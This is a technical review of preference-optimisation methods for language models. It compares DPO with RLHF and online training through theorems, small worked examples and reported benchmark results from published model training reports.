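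The remaining practical difference is which of the equally good solutions training finds. If a reward model's scores for a prompt span at most $R$ points, the best policy for those scores makes no answer more than $\exp(R/\beta)$ times as likely as the reference model does. If $R$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer's probability can rise from one in a billion to at most about one in 45,000. DPO has no such limit on answers outside its dataset. How their probabilities change depends on how the network generalises and when training stops.

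Xu and colleagues saw this difference in a test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, using simple neural networks and preference pairs that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also scored some unseen answers too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low. The reference probability here was well above zero, so the problem can occur without the extreme assumption in the proof. However, the test was very small, and the researchers designed it to illustrate their theorem.

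*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a condition on coverage. As *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes it, DPO needs a constant $C$ such that no policy the model can represent makes any answer more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does. This is a severe requirement for a language model. There are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers, so the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less. A policy that always wrote that answer would require $C$ to be at least $10^{470}$.

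Online methods need weaker coverage. Their KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, so the data only have to cover answers that a nearby policy might generate.

New samples can also correct the mistake directly. If a policy chose $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time, 18% of the pairs sampled from it would contain both. If $y_3$ were a bad answer, judges would soon mark it down. Zeng and colleagues suggest online DPO as a possible remedy and advise against DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly.

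Coverage is unlikely to explain the whole gap between online and offline training. Swamy and colleagues point out that DPO with an added KL penalty on sampled answers does not fully close the gap, and that SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without a reference model. The gap also persisted in their experiments when online and offline training used the same form of regularisation. Gopalan and colleagues question whether DPO training would ever produce the policy in Song and colleagues' counterexample, which has an implicit reward close to the true one but lies far from the reference model.

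### When the policy cannot represent the true reward

Even with perfect coverage and unlimited data, DPO can fail if the policy is too limited. Gopalan and colleagues explain this geometrically. A reward function assigns a number to each answer to each prompt, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per answer. The implicit rewards that a policy can produce form a surface in that space, with at most as many dimensions as the policy has parameters. A language model's billions of parameters are very few compared with $10^{470}$ possible answers, so the true reward will usually lie off the surface.

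DPO then picks the point on the surface that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\hat p_{ij}\big)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the dataset compares answers $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the true chance that judges prefer $i$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the chance implied by the policy. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it, and the counts make no difference as long as the data compare enough answers. If the true reward lies off the surface, the counts determine which errors DPO accepts.

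Their example has three answers, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each answer has a probability of one third. The correct order is $a_2$, then $a_1$, then $a_3$, but the policy can't rank the answers this way, because the probability of $a_3$ always lies between the other two.

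Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. Judges prefer $a_1$ to $a_3$ 73% of the time, and DPO fits this by raising $\theta$, which also makes $a_2$, the best answer, less likely. The exact solutions for $\beta = 1$ are as follows.

| Training | $a_1$ (reward 2) | $a_2$ (reward 3) | $a_3$ (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
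| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, 98% of comparisons between $a_1$ and $a_3$ | 64% | 10% | 26% | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the correct rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO favours the second-best answer and ends up with a lower average reward than it started with. RLHF with correct rewards cannot do this, because keeping the reference model would always be better than adopting a policy with a lower average reward. If the other two comparisons are equally common, DPO lowers the average reward once comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_3$ outnumber each of them by more than about 3.6 to 1, whatever the value of $\beta$.

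This failure is more extreme than likelihood displacement, because the best answer loses probability while a worse one gains. Gradient descent does not cause it, because the policy in the third row exactly minimises the loss. The reference model gives every answer a probability of one third, so the coverage condition holds with $C = 3$. DPO can therefore fail despite good coverage when the policy class is too weak.

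The comparison assumes that RLHF has learned all three rewards correctly. It would do so with unlimited data and a flexible reward model, because even 1% of the comparisons would be enough to determine the reward for $a_2$. Lopsided counts in a small dataset could cause errors in the reward model too.

### The AuxDPO repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that lets DPO fit the part of the reward the policy cannot represent. It gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number, $\delta$, and adds it to the answer's implicit reward. On its own this would defeat the purpose, because training could fit the preferences with the extra numbers and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore penalises values of $\delta$ that break the condition

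$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \delta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = 0$$

Adding a $\delta$ that satisfies this condition to the reward would not change the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy away from the reference model. The extra numbers can then account for the rest of the reward, but not for the part that should change the policy.

In the three-answer example, the gradients at the start are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires $\delta$ to be the same for $a_1$ and $a_2$. The true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 then split into −0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the policy and 2.5, 2.5 and 1 for $\delta$. This fits every comparison exactly, so the comparison counts no longer affect the result. With $\beta = 1$, the policy gives the best answer a probability of 51%, more than either DPO run in the table but less than RLHF's 66%. AuxDPO matches RLHF closely only when $\beta$ is large and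 the policy stays near the reference model.

The researchers tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects including mathematics, law and chemistry. They trained the model either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on pairs of right and wrong answers from 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

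| Training | All subjects, trained on UltraFeedback | Mathematics, trained on UltraFeedback | All subjects, trained on MMLU-Pro | Mathematics, trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 11.8 | 25.4 | 11.8 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 16.5 | 46.6 | 29.0 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 18.0 | 47.2 | 29.3 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 | 30.2 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 22.3 | 52.0 | 30.8 |

AuxDPO had the highest score in every column. Its lead over DPO in mathematics was 5.8 points after training on UltraFeedback but only 1.8 after training on MMLU-Pro. The second comparison used a fifth of the questions, spread over many subjects, so 1.8 points could be noise.

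These results show that the new loss can help, but they are weaker evidence that misspecification limited DPO. The extra numbers also let training fit a noisy or unusual pair without changing the policy much, which might improve results even if the policy could represent the true reward. The comparison did not include RLHF, which AuxDPO is supposed to approximate.

### Weak policies and weak reward models

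RLHF can also fall short, because its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. Shi and colleagues worked out which method does better depending on whether the policy or the reward model is too limited. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Result |
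|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the two models can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

DPO can do worse than RLHF when three answers have rewards of 1, 1 and 0. If the policy has the same one-parameter form as before, raising the probability of $a_1$ lowers that of $a_2$, and vice versa. With equal numbers of each comparison, the preferences for $a_1$ and $a_2$ cancel out in DPO's training, so its policy gives every answer a probability of one third, including the worthless one. RLHF can instead favour one good answer over the other. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its best policy gives the worthless answer a probability of less than 0.01%.

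Now suppose the policy can represent any distribution over the answers, but the reward model has this restricted form, so its score for $a_3$ is always halfway between the other two. The reward model fits the preferences best by giving all three answers the same score. RLHF then leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO can reach the best policy. With $\beta$ at 1, that policy gives each good answer a probability of 42% and the worthless one 16%.

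Gopalan and colleagues object that the example with a weak policy depends on perfect symmetry, and that DPO only fails to improve the policy there. Their own example is stronger because DPO makes the policy worse.

If the reward model and the policy are too limited in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, but online DPO can beat both. RLHF fits its reward model once, to answers from the reference model. Online DPO keeps fitting its implicit reward to the policy's current answers, so it can give up accuracy on answers that no longer matter. This is an advantage over the standard form of RLHF, and a developer could reduce it by retraining the reward model on new answers.

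Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). For the true reward, they used an existing model that scores how harmless an answer is. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and output layer. The DPO runs were online, and each experiment used three random seeds.

RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to a particularly poor reward model. These results match the theory, but freezing layers may also make a network harder to train, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from a limit on which policies the network can represent. The experiment also measured harmlessness, which is very different from multi-step reasoning.

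The paper also cites larger studies, including one in which PPO outperformed DPO on APPS, where test results provide a perfect reward. That result is consistent with a weak policy class, but the two methods differed in too many other ways for the comparison to be a clean test of the theory.

### How far the proofs apply to reasoning

Mathematics with a checkable answer seems to fit the case of a correct reward and a limited policy class. The reward is correct by definition if the goal is a correct final answer, but the policy class may not contain the best policy. In the earlier example of a model that starts at 20% accuracy, the best policy with $\beta$ at 0.1 is almost always right. No small model in the experiments above came close to that accuracy on MATH, though poor generalisation or incomplete training could also explain the gap. If the policy class is the limit, Shi and colleagues'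 result implies that reinforcement learning should do at least as well as DPO, which is consistent with most direct comparisons.

However, the proofs assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and pairs built from a correctness check do not follow it. No finite margin minimises the DPO loss on such pairs, so the proofs cannot be used to predict where training will stop. The proofs also assume unlimited data, but a mathematics dataset may have only one or two pairs per problem.

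The size of any loss is also unknown. In the three-answer example, changing only the mix of comparisons lowered the probability of the best answer from 48% to 10%. Nobody has measured how uneven this mix is in a typical reasoning dataset, or how far the true reward is from what a particular language model can represent.

Shi and colleagues also state that when the policy class is too weak, online sampling cannot always close the gap between DPO and RLHF, which seems to conflict with the experiments on mathematics. They say this applies even to PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to bring the online DPO objective close to the RLHF one. PILAF mixes ordinary pairs from the current policy with pairs in which one answer comes from an exaggerated version of the policy and the other from a version pulled back towards the reference model. PILAF's approximation gets worse as rewards grow larger or when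 the implicit reward fits them badly. In the GPT-2 experiments, RLHF gained a clear advantage over online DPO as the reward scale rose from 0.4 to 4.

The theorem proves that there is at least one problem on which online DPO ends up no better than offline DPO, but it gives no evidence that such problems are common. Online sampling works well in Gopalan and colleagues' example. If both answers in every pair come from the current policy, DPO with $\beta = 1$ converges to a 63% probability for the best answer, compared with 10% when it trains on the lopsided dataset and 66% for RLHF. Most of the shortfall came from the lopsided counts, which fresh samples correct. A small gap remains because fresh samples do not change what the policy can represent, and DPO still fits preference probabilities instead of maximising the average reward.

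The theorem is therefore compatible with the mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, in which online DPO matched GRPO. Their Llama model may have had enough capacity for the gap to be negligible. The theorem also assumes a fixed reference model, but they replaced theirs with the current policy at every update. With a changing reference model, online DPO does not fit a single reward function to the preferences, so the argument about projecting a reward onto a surface no longer applies.

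Their experiment on everyday requests is closer to the theorem's setting because the reference model stayed fixed. Online DPO beat GRPO there, so if a limited policy class hurt online DPO, other differences between the methods outweighed the effect.

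## Whether a reward model is easier to learn than a policy

RLHF often beats offline DPO even when both start from the same preference pairs. This is puzzling because a reward model adds no information to those pairs and may lose some. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods agree under ideal conditions. They argue that RLHF does better in practice because a reward model takes less data to learn than a policy, since recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

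### Checking a solution and finding one

Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking a completed one takes a couple of minutes, because it only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. This difference is called a generation-verification gap, and computer scientists widely believe that many problems have one. In RLHF, the reward model is the verifier and the policy is the generator.

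Swamy and colleagues use a maze to illustrate how a reward model can need less data than a policy. The reward model only has to learn that judges prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas learning a policy directly requires examples that show which way to turn in every square.

Suppose the maze has 100 squares and only the location of the exit is unknown, so there are 100 possible rewards. If a policy picks one of four directions in each square, there are about $10^{60}$ possible policies. The number of examples needed to find the right candidate grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 4.6 for the rewards and 139 for the policies. Learning the policy directly could therefore take about 30 times as much data. Once the reward is known, reinforcement learning can compute the route without further examples.

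RLHF therefore chooses only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues proved that if the policy class contains the best policy for every simple reward, RLHF finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the preferences. They know of no practical way to restrict DPO's search to the same set.

One objection is that reward models are usually about as large as policies, so they can represent just as many functions. Swamy and colleagues reply that large neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. This is a common observation in deep learning, but their theorem assumes a simple reward model and does not prove that training will find one.

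DPO still faces the difficulty of learning a policy, because fitting its implicit reward to preferences means learning the policy itself. With an ordinary reward model, reinforcement learning is needed to get from the reward to a policy, and DPO has to learn the result of that step from the preference pairs.

### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. None of their experiments involved mathematics or programming.

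They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, so differences between DPO and PPO could not affect the results. The offline runs trained on about 93,000 human preference pairs. For the online runs, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one extra output layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the two that the reward model rated highest and lowest became a new pair. They call this online DPO, but the policy wrote all its summaries before training on them began, so it is closer to one round of iterative DPO.

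The table gives the percentage of comparisons with human-written summaries that each model won, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2 | – |
| New summaries, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
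| New summaries, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same number of updates from the same starting point, new summaries gave a lead of about 6 points at both model sizes. Training the smaller offline DPO model on new summaries added 9.6 points, while a second pass through the original pairs added 2.5. The reward model had therefore learned something from the pairs that the policy had not.

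The policy had written both summaries in each new pair, and choosing the best and worst of 25 may have made them differ more in quality than the original pairs did. Either change could help DPO even if reward models were no easier to learn than policies.

### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations, including Tang and colleagues' conclusion that fresh answers are valuable in themselves. They object that the labels on those answers come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, and that one could in principle compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling. Even so, fresh answers might still help a network trained for a limited time by gradient descent.

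Poor control of the distance from the reference model may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. A third possibility is that extra examples make optimisation easier even if they contain no new information. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts used to generate summaries. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

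A round of new summaries also helped when the preference data was less varied, so the benefit did not depend on reward models making better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers replaced the human preference pairs, which compared summaries from many different models, with pairs written entirely by the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then scored 56.8%, and a round of new summaries raised that model to 65.2%.

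However, when training started from the fine-tuned model, the method using new summaries scored only 58.8%, and its lead over offline DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0, which is about the sampling error of a single run. Swamy and colleagues expected a small difference here, since both methods trained on summaries from the same model and differed mainly in where the labels came from. But the smaller lead also suggests that much of the lead in the main experiment came from training on the model's own summaries.

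The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The experiments supported this, but Swamy and colleagues consider it incomplete, because the reward models also did better on held-out pairs of the familiar kind. The table gives the likelihood each model assigned to the judges' choices on those pairs. A model that always guessed 50% would score 0.5.

| Reward model | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
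|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Implicit reward without a reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

These scores depend on confidence as well as ranking, so a DPO model that ranks most pairs correctly by small margins can still score close to 0.5. A second test avoided this problem by using each model to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, which depends only on ranking. With enough summaries to choose from, the models placed in the same order as in the first test.

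The researchers also trained the separate reward models at ten times the learning rate of the implicit ones. They had found that DPO worked much better at a low rate, but the best rate for writing summaries may not be the best for ranking them.

### Making verification as hard as generation

If the explanation is right, new answers should stop helping when checking an answer is no easier than generating one. Swamy and colleagues first looked for evidence that checking is easier in ordinary summarisation. They used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose between summaries. The size of the reward model made almost no difference, while larger policies did better, which suggests that judging a summary takes a smaller model than writing one.

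They then made generation easier by asking for two-word summaries. A policy hardly has to plan ahead when it chooses so few tokens, so learning which summaries are good is nearly the same as learning to write them. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs and the labels.

Their other test made verification harder. They scored each summary by ROUGE-L, which measures how many of its words also appear, in the same order, in a reference summary that the models are never given. A perfect verifier would need the reference summary for every post, and a model with that information could write the summary too.

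| Task, with the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Offline DPO | After a round with new summaries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries (win rate) | 49.7 | 59.3 | +9.6 |
| Two-word summaries (win rate) | 21.9 | 23.2 | +1.3 |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 | −0.002 |

The benefit nearly disappeared in both tests, as predicted. A second pass of offline DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, to 0.358.

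This is the best evidence for the explanation, but both test results could have other explanations. A learned reward model has no access to the hidden reference summaries, so its labels in the ROUGE-L test may have been poor. The shorter summaries left the policy fewer ways to make mistakes that its original training pairs did not cover, which could make fresh answers matter less even if the reward model were no easier to learn than the policy.

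The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, since enough pairs would determine the policy completely. In a separate experiment, Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the preference data and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They infer that closing the gap in summarisation would take far more pairs than they had, which is possible, but the experiment did not confirm the prediction.

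### A theorem about sample size

Shi and colleagues proved that DPO can need more data than a reward model even if both can represent the truth. A reward model has to learn only the reward, while DPO's policy must also learn the value function, which depends on what the reference model tends to generate next.

Suppose an answer has two tokens and gets a reward of 1 if the second is good and 0 otherwise. The first token is A or B. After A, the reference model writes a good second token 90% of the time, and after B only 10%. A reward model needs to learn only which second tokens are good. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy must also raise the odds of A against B by a factor of 2.2, even though the reward doesn't depend on the first token.

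The theorem concerns answers of two tokens. It describes the first token by $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. The value function mixes the reward with the reference model's habits, so the target that DPO has to learn can depend on all $d$ features. After training on $n$ pairs, the average squared errors in the reward differences are of these orders:

$$\text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n}$$

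If $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 50$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, and we ignore the constants, DPO's error is 0.001. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the reward model's error is about 0.00035, roughly a third as large. DPO would need about 2.9 million pairs to reach the same error.

The advantage depends on the reward being sparse, meaning that few features affect it. In this example, the advantage disappears once about 145 of the 1,000 features affect the reward. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an effective reward model can use between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features, so 5% is plausible for ordinary preferences. It is unclear whether the correctness of a long proof or program depends on so few features.

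Achieving the better error rate also requires finding the best set of 50 features among about $10^{85}$ possible sets. For a computationally practical method, the guaranteed error is of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, or about 0.019 here, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem does not establish that it beats DPO at this sample size. Developers also normally train reward models by gradient descent without forcing them to be sparse.

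The proof holds fixed the part of the model that scores the second token, and it does not directly extend to answers of three or more tokens. Shi and colleagues argue that the intuition still applies to these longer answers, because a policy always has to learn the value function as well as the reward.

An experiment tested the prediction with GPT-2 Large on a dataset of paired answers, labelled separately for which was better and which was safer. DPO models and separate reward models were trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 samples, and every model ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly. As the number of samples fell, the separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards on both kinds of preference. This supports the claim about data efficiency, but the experiment did not test whether sparsity was the reason.

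### Separating the reward model from the fresh answers

Iterative DPO usually adds a reward model and fresh answers at the same time. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) separated the effects of the two in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They used Pythia models on the HH-RLHF dialogue data, with a larger Mistral model in place of human judges.

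In one experiment, the policy generated new answers in three rounds, and either a separate reward model or DPO's implicit reward labelled them. Another experiment tested DP3O, a method that uses a separate reward model but generates no new answers. DP3O mixes DPO's all-or-nothing labels with the reward model's estimated probabilities. If training uses only these estimates and the reward model gives the chosen answer a 70% chance of being preferred, training stops widening the margin between the two answers once it reaches 0.85.

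The table gives the average win rate of the 2.8-billion-parameter model against the starting model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers.

| Training | New answers? | Source of labels | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | Original labels | 63.3 |
| DP3O | No | Original labels and separate reward model | 68.0 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Implicit reward | 66.8 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Separate reward model | 72.7 |

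Both new answers and a separate reward model seem to improve DPO, at least in dialogue. New answers labelled by the implicit reward added 3.5 points to offline DPO, and labels from a separate reward model added another 5.9. Without new answers, the separate reward model closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Softer labels alone do not explain this improvement, because two methods that softened every label by the same amount scored below ordinary DPO.

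The separate reward model again trained at ten times the policy's learning rate, so some of its advantage may come from better training settings. In a different test, Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate for both and assigned the preference labels at random. The implicit reward model memorised these labels almost perfectly, while the separate reward model did no better than chance. The separate model's final layer had about 2,000 parameters, compared with 103 million in the layer that produces the policy's token probabilities. Swamy and colleagues assume that reward models have a strong bias towards simple patterns.

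A reward model can also do harm if the labels are poor. When the researchers flipped 45% of the labels, iterative DPO won 11.3% of comparisons after three rounds, because each round trained the policy further on the reward model's mistakes. Offline DPO won 37.6%.

The improvement in dialogue did not protect mathematical ability. Zhang and colleagues also trained two larger models on UltraFeedback and measured their accuracy on GSM8K:

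| Model | Fine-tuned | After DPO | After DP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.1 | 21.8 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.3 | 38.7 | 43.3 |

DP3O did better than DPO on both models but left them worse at mathematics than before preference training. A more accurate model of general preferences was not enough to improve reasoning.

### Ranking answers without being able to write them

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit reward models often rank new answers less accurately, but they dispute that this is because the models must learn to generate good answers before they can recognise them. If that were the reason, implicit reward models should do badly on problems that are easy to check but hard to solve.

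A policy can learn to rank correct answers above wrong ones without learning to generate them. Its implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of $\delta$ even if the probability of a correct answer grows by at most a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy could rank all solutions correctly and still solve the problem only about once in 45 million attempts.

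One experiment tested this with Pythia-1B on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. On new pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit reward model picked out the valid route 99.3% of the time and the separate reward model 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit model generated no valid routes.

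This is strong evidence against the idea that an implicit reward model is inaccurate because it must first learn to generate. It is weaker evidence against the claim about sample size, because the researchers did not measure how many pairs each model needed. It also shows a failure that matters for DPO, which is meant to produce a policy that can solve problems. Reinforcement learning would struggle here too, because the policy would almost never find a valid route to reinforce.

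Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each reward depends on an answer's exact wording. A separate reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to reflect the text's meaning. An implicit reward is a sum over the answer's particular tokens, so training can raise the reward for one answer while lowering it for another that means the same thing in different words.

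To show this, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the separate reward models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing. The original test used only four answers of each type, so ordinary training data should cause a less extreme failure.

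They also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets. After training on UltraFeedback, separate reward models were generally more accurate than implicit ones on similar answers and on answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did about as well or better.

After training on RewardMATH, a dataset for judging solutions to mathematics problems, both kinds of model were almost perfectly accurate on held-out pairs, so the test was too easy to reveal much difference between them. The separate reward models did better on a second set of mathematics pairs, which the researchers treat as similar content in different wording, but not on code or general conversation.

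A correct solution can take many forms, so sensitivity to wording could make DPO's implicit reward less reliable in mathematics. But these results do not show that separate reward models are generally better at judging reasoning.

### What remains when a rule can check the answer

Most of the mathematics and programming experiments used no learned reward model, because a rule compared the final answer with a known solution or tests checked the program. The ease of learning a reward model therefore cannot explain why offline DPO did worse in those experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same checking tool to label solutions for offline and online DPO, yet offline DPO scored 5 points lower than online DPO on Math500.

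Part of the argument still applies, because solving a problem remains harder than checking the answer. A fixed collection of solutions may therefore be too small to teach a policy how to solve new problems, even if every label is correct. Reinforcement learning can use computation to make up for the missing examples, as long as the policy sometimes succeeds. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap between online and offline training on tasks that need longer planning, which may include long mathematical solutions.

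Their full argument also covers reward models learned from right-or-wrong labels. Developers might need such a model for proofs written in ordinary language, where matching a final answer is not enough. But judging a proof can be difficult, and the finding that small reward models are good enough for summaries may not carry over. Ivison and colleagues, for instance, got better GSM8K results with a larger reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data.

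An experiment on mathematics or code could settle how much the reward model matters. The researchers would start with a fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions, train a policy on them with offline DPO, and train a separate reward model on the same pairs from the same starting checkpoint. The policy would then write new solutions to the same problems. Three copies of it would train on these solutions with the DPO loss, with labels from a different source for each copy:

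- DPO's implicit reward
- The separate reward model
- The correctness check

If the separate reward model produced a better policy than the implicit reward, and one nearly as good as the correctness check produced, that would support Swamy and colleagues. If only the correctness check helped, the advantage of online training would come from new information about which solutions are right. Repeating the experiment with more pairs and with longer solutions would test their other predictions, that a separate reward model helps less when data are plentiful and more when a problem requires more planning.

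## How published models combine DPO and reinforcement learning

Since late 2024, several teams have used DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other to train models for release. Their technical reports cover models of up to 405 billion parameters, far larger than those in most controlled experiments, and some include scores after each stage. However, the stages differ in data and computing budget as well as in algorithm, so a larger gain from one stage does not show that its algorithm is better.

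### Llama 3's choice of DPO

Meta trained its Llama 3 models with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the team wanted a simple procedure and considered reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale. The team also tried PPO, which needed more computation and performed worse than DPO.

Llama 3's developers chose DPO but still used reward models and newly generated answers. For mathematics, the model generated several solutions to each problem, and the developers kept those that reached the correct answer. They trained reward models to remove solutions with faulty steps, and on harder problems they combined a step-scoring model with tree search to find valid solutions. For code, the model revised its programs using the results of running them, and about 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after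 revision.

These solutions became examples for supervised fine-tuning. The largest Llama 3 model scored 73.8% on MATH, but this is weak evidence of what offline DPO can do alone, because much of the sampling and checking took place outside the DPO stage.

### Tülu 3 and the three-stage order

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, added reinforcement learning as a third stage after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and used PPO with verifiable rewards in the third stage.

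The DPO stage used about 354,000 preference pairs. The answers came from the fine-tuned Tülu model and other models, and a language model judged which were better. The reinforcement learning stage used about 30,000 prompts. Half were the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, and the rest were instructions that a program could check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

Lambert and colleagues used DPO on the preference data mainly because it needed less computation. In a comparison with little tuning, PPO with a learned reward model had slightly lower average scores than DPO. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one. They accept that PPO might have scored higher than DPO with more tuning or computation.

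The table gives the score after supervised fine-tuning, then the change in points from each later stage.

| Model size | Test | After fine-tuning | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | GSM8K | 76.2 | +8.1 | +3.3 |
| 8 billion | MATH | 31.5 | +10.5 | +1.7 |
| 8 billion | HumanEval+ (code) | 81.4 | −2.8 | +0.6 |
| 70 billion | GSM8K | 91.1 | +2.4 | 0.0 |
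| 70 billion | MATH | 53.7 | +8.6 | +0.7 |
| 70 billion | HumanEval+ (code) | 87.3 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| 405 billion | GSM8K | 93.6 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| 405 billion | MATH | 63.4 | −3.5 | +7.4 |
| 405 billion | HumanEval+ (code) | 93.3 | +0.6 | −1.0 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in mathematics for the two smaller models. It lowered the largest model's MATH score, but reinforcement learning then raised the score above its level before DPO. The small changes on HumanEval+ are weak evidence about reinforcement learning for code, because that stage included no programming problems.

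The reinforcement learning gains also depend on which checkpoint the developers kept. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the released version, but those runs tended to do worse on other tests.

The same institute used this order for its OLMo 2 models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), reinforcement learning after DPO raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 2.1 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.6 for the 7-billion model and 1.4 for the 13-billion model.

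### DPO on reasoning traces

In 2025, developers increasingly trained models to write a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before answering. DeepSeek trained R1 this way with GRPO. It trained a related model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Most open reasoning projects at the time did not use DPO either. *Olmo 3* cites two that used only supervised fine-tuning and one exception, SmolLM 3, which used DPO but no reinforcement learning.

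The Allen Institute for AI trained its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, in three stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the data for the 7-billion-parameter version: about 2.3 million traces for supervised fine-tuning, 200,000 pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

In every DPO pair, the chosen trace came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model with about a fiftieth as many parameters, so the developers did not need anyone to rank the traces. They call this approach delta learning because it relies more on the difference in quality between the two traces than on the quality of either.

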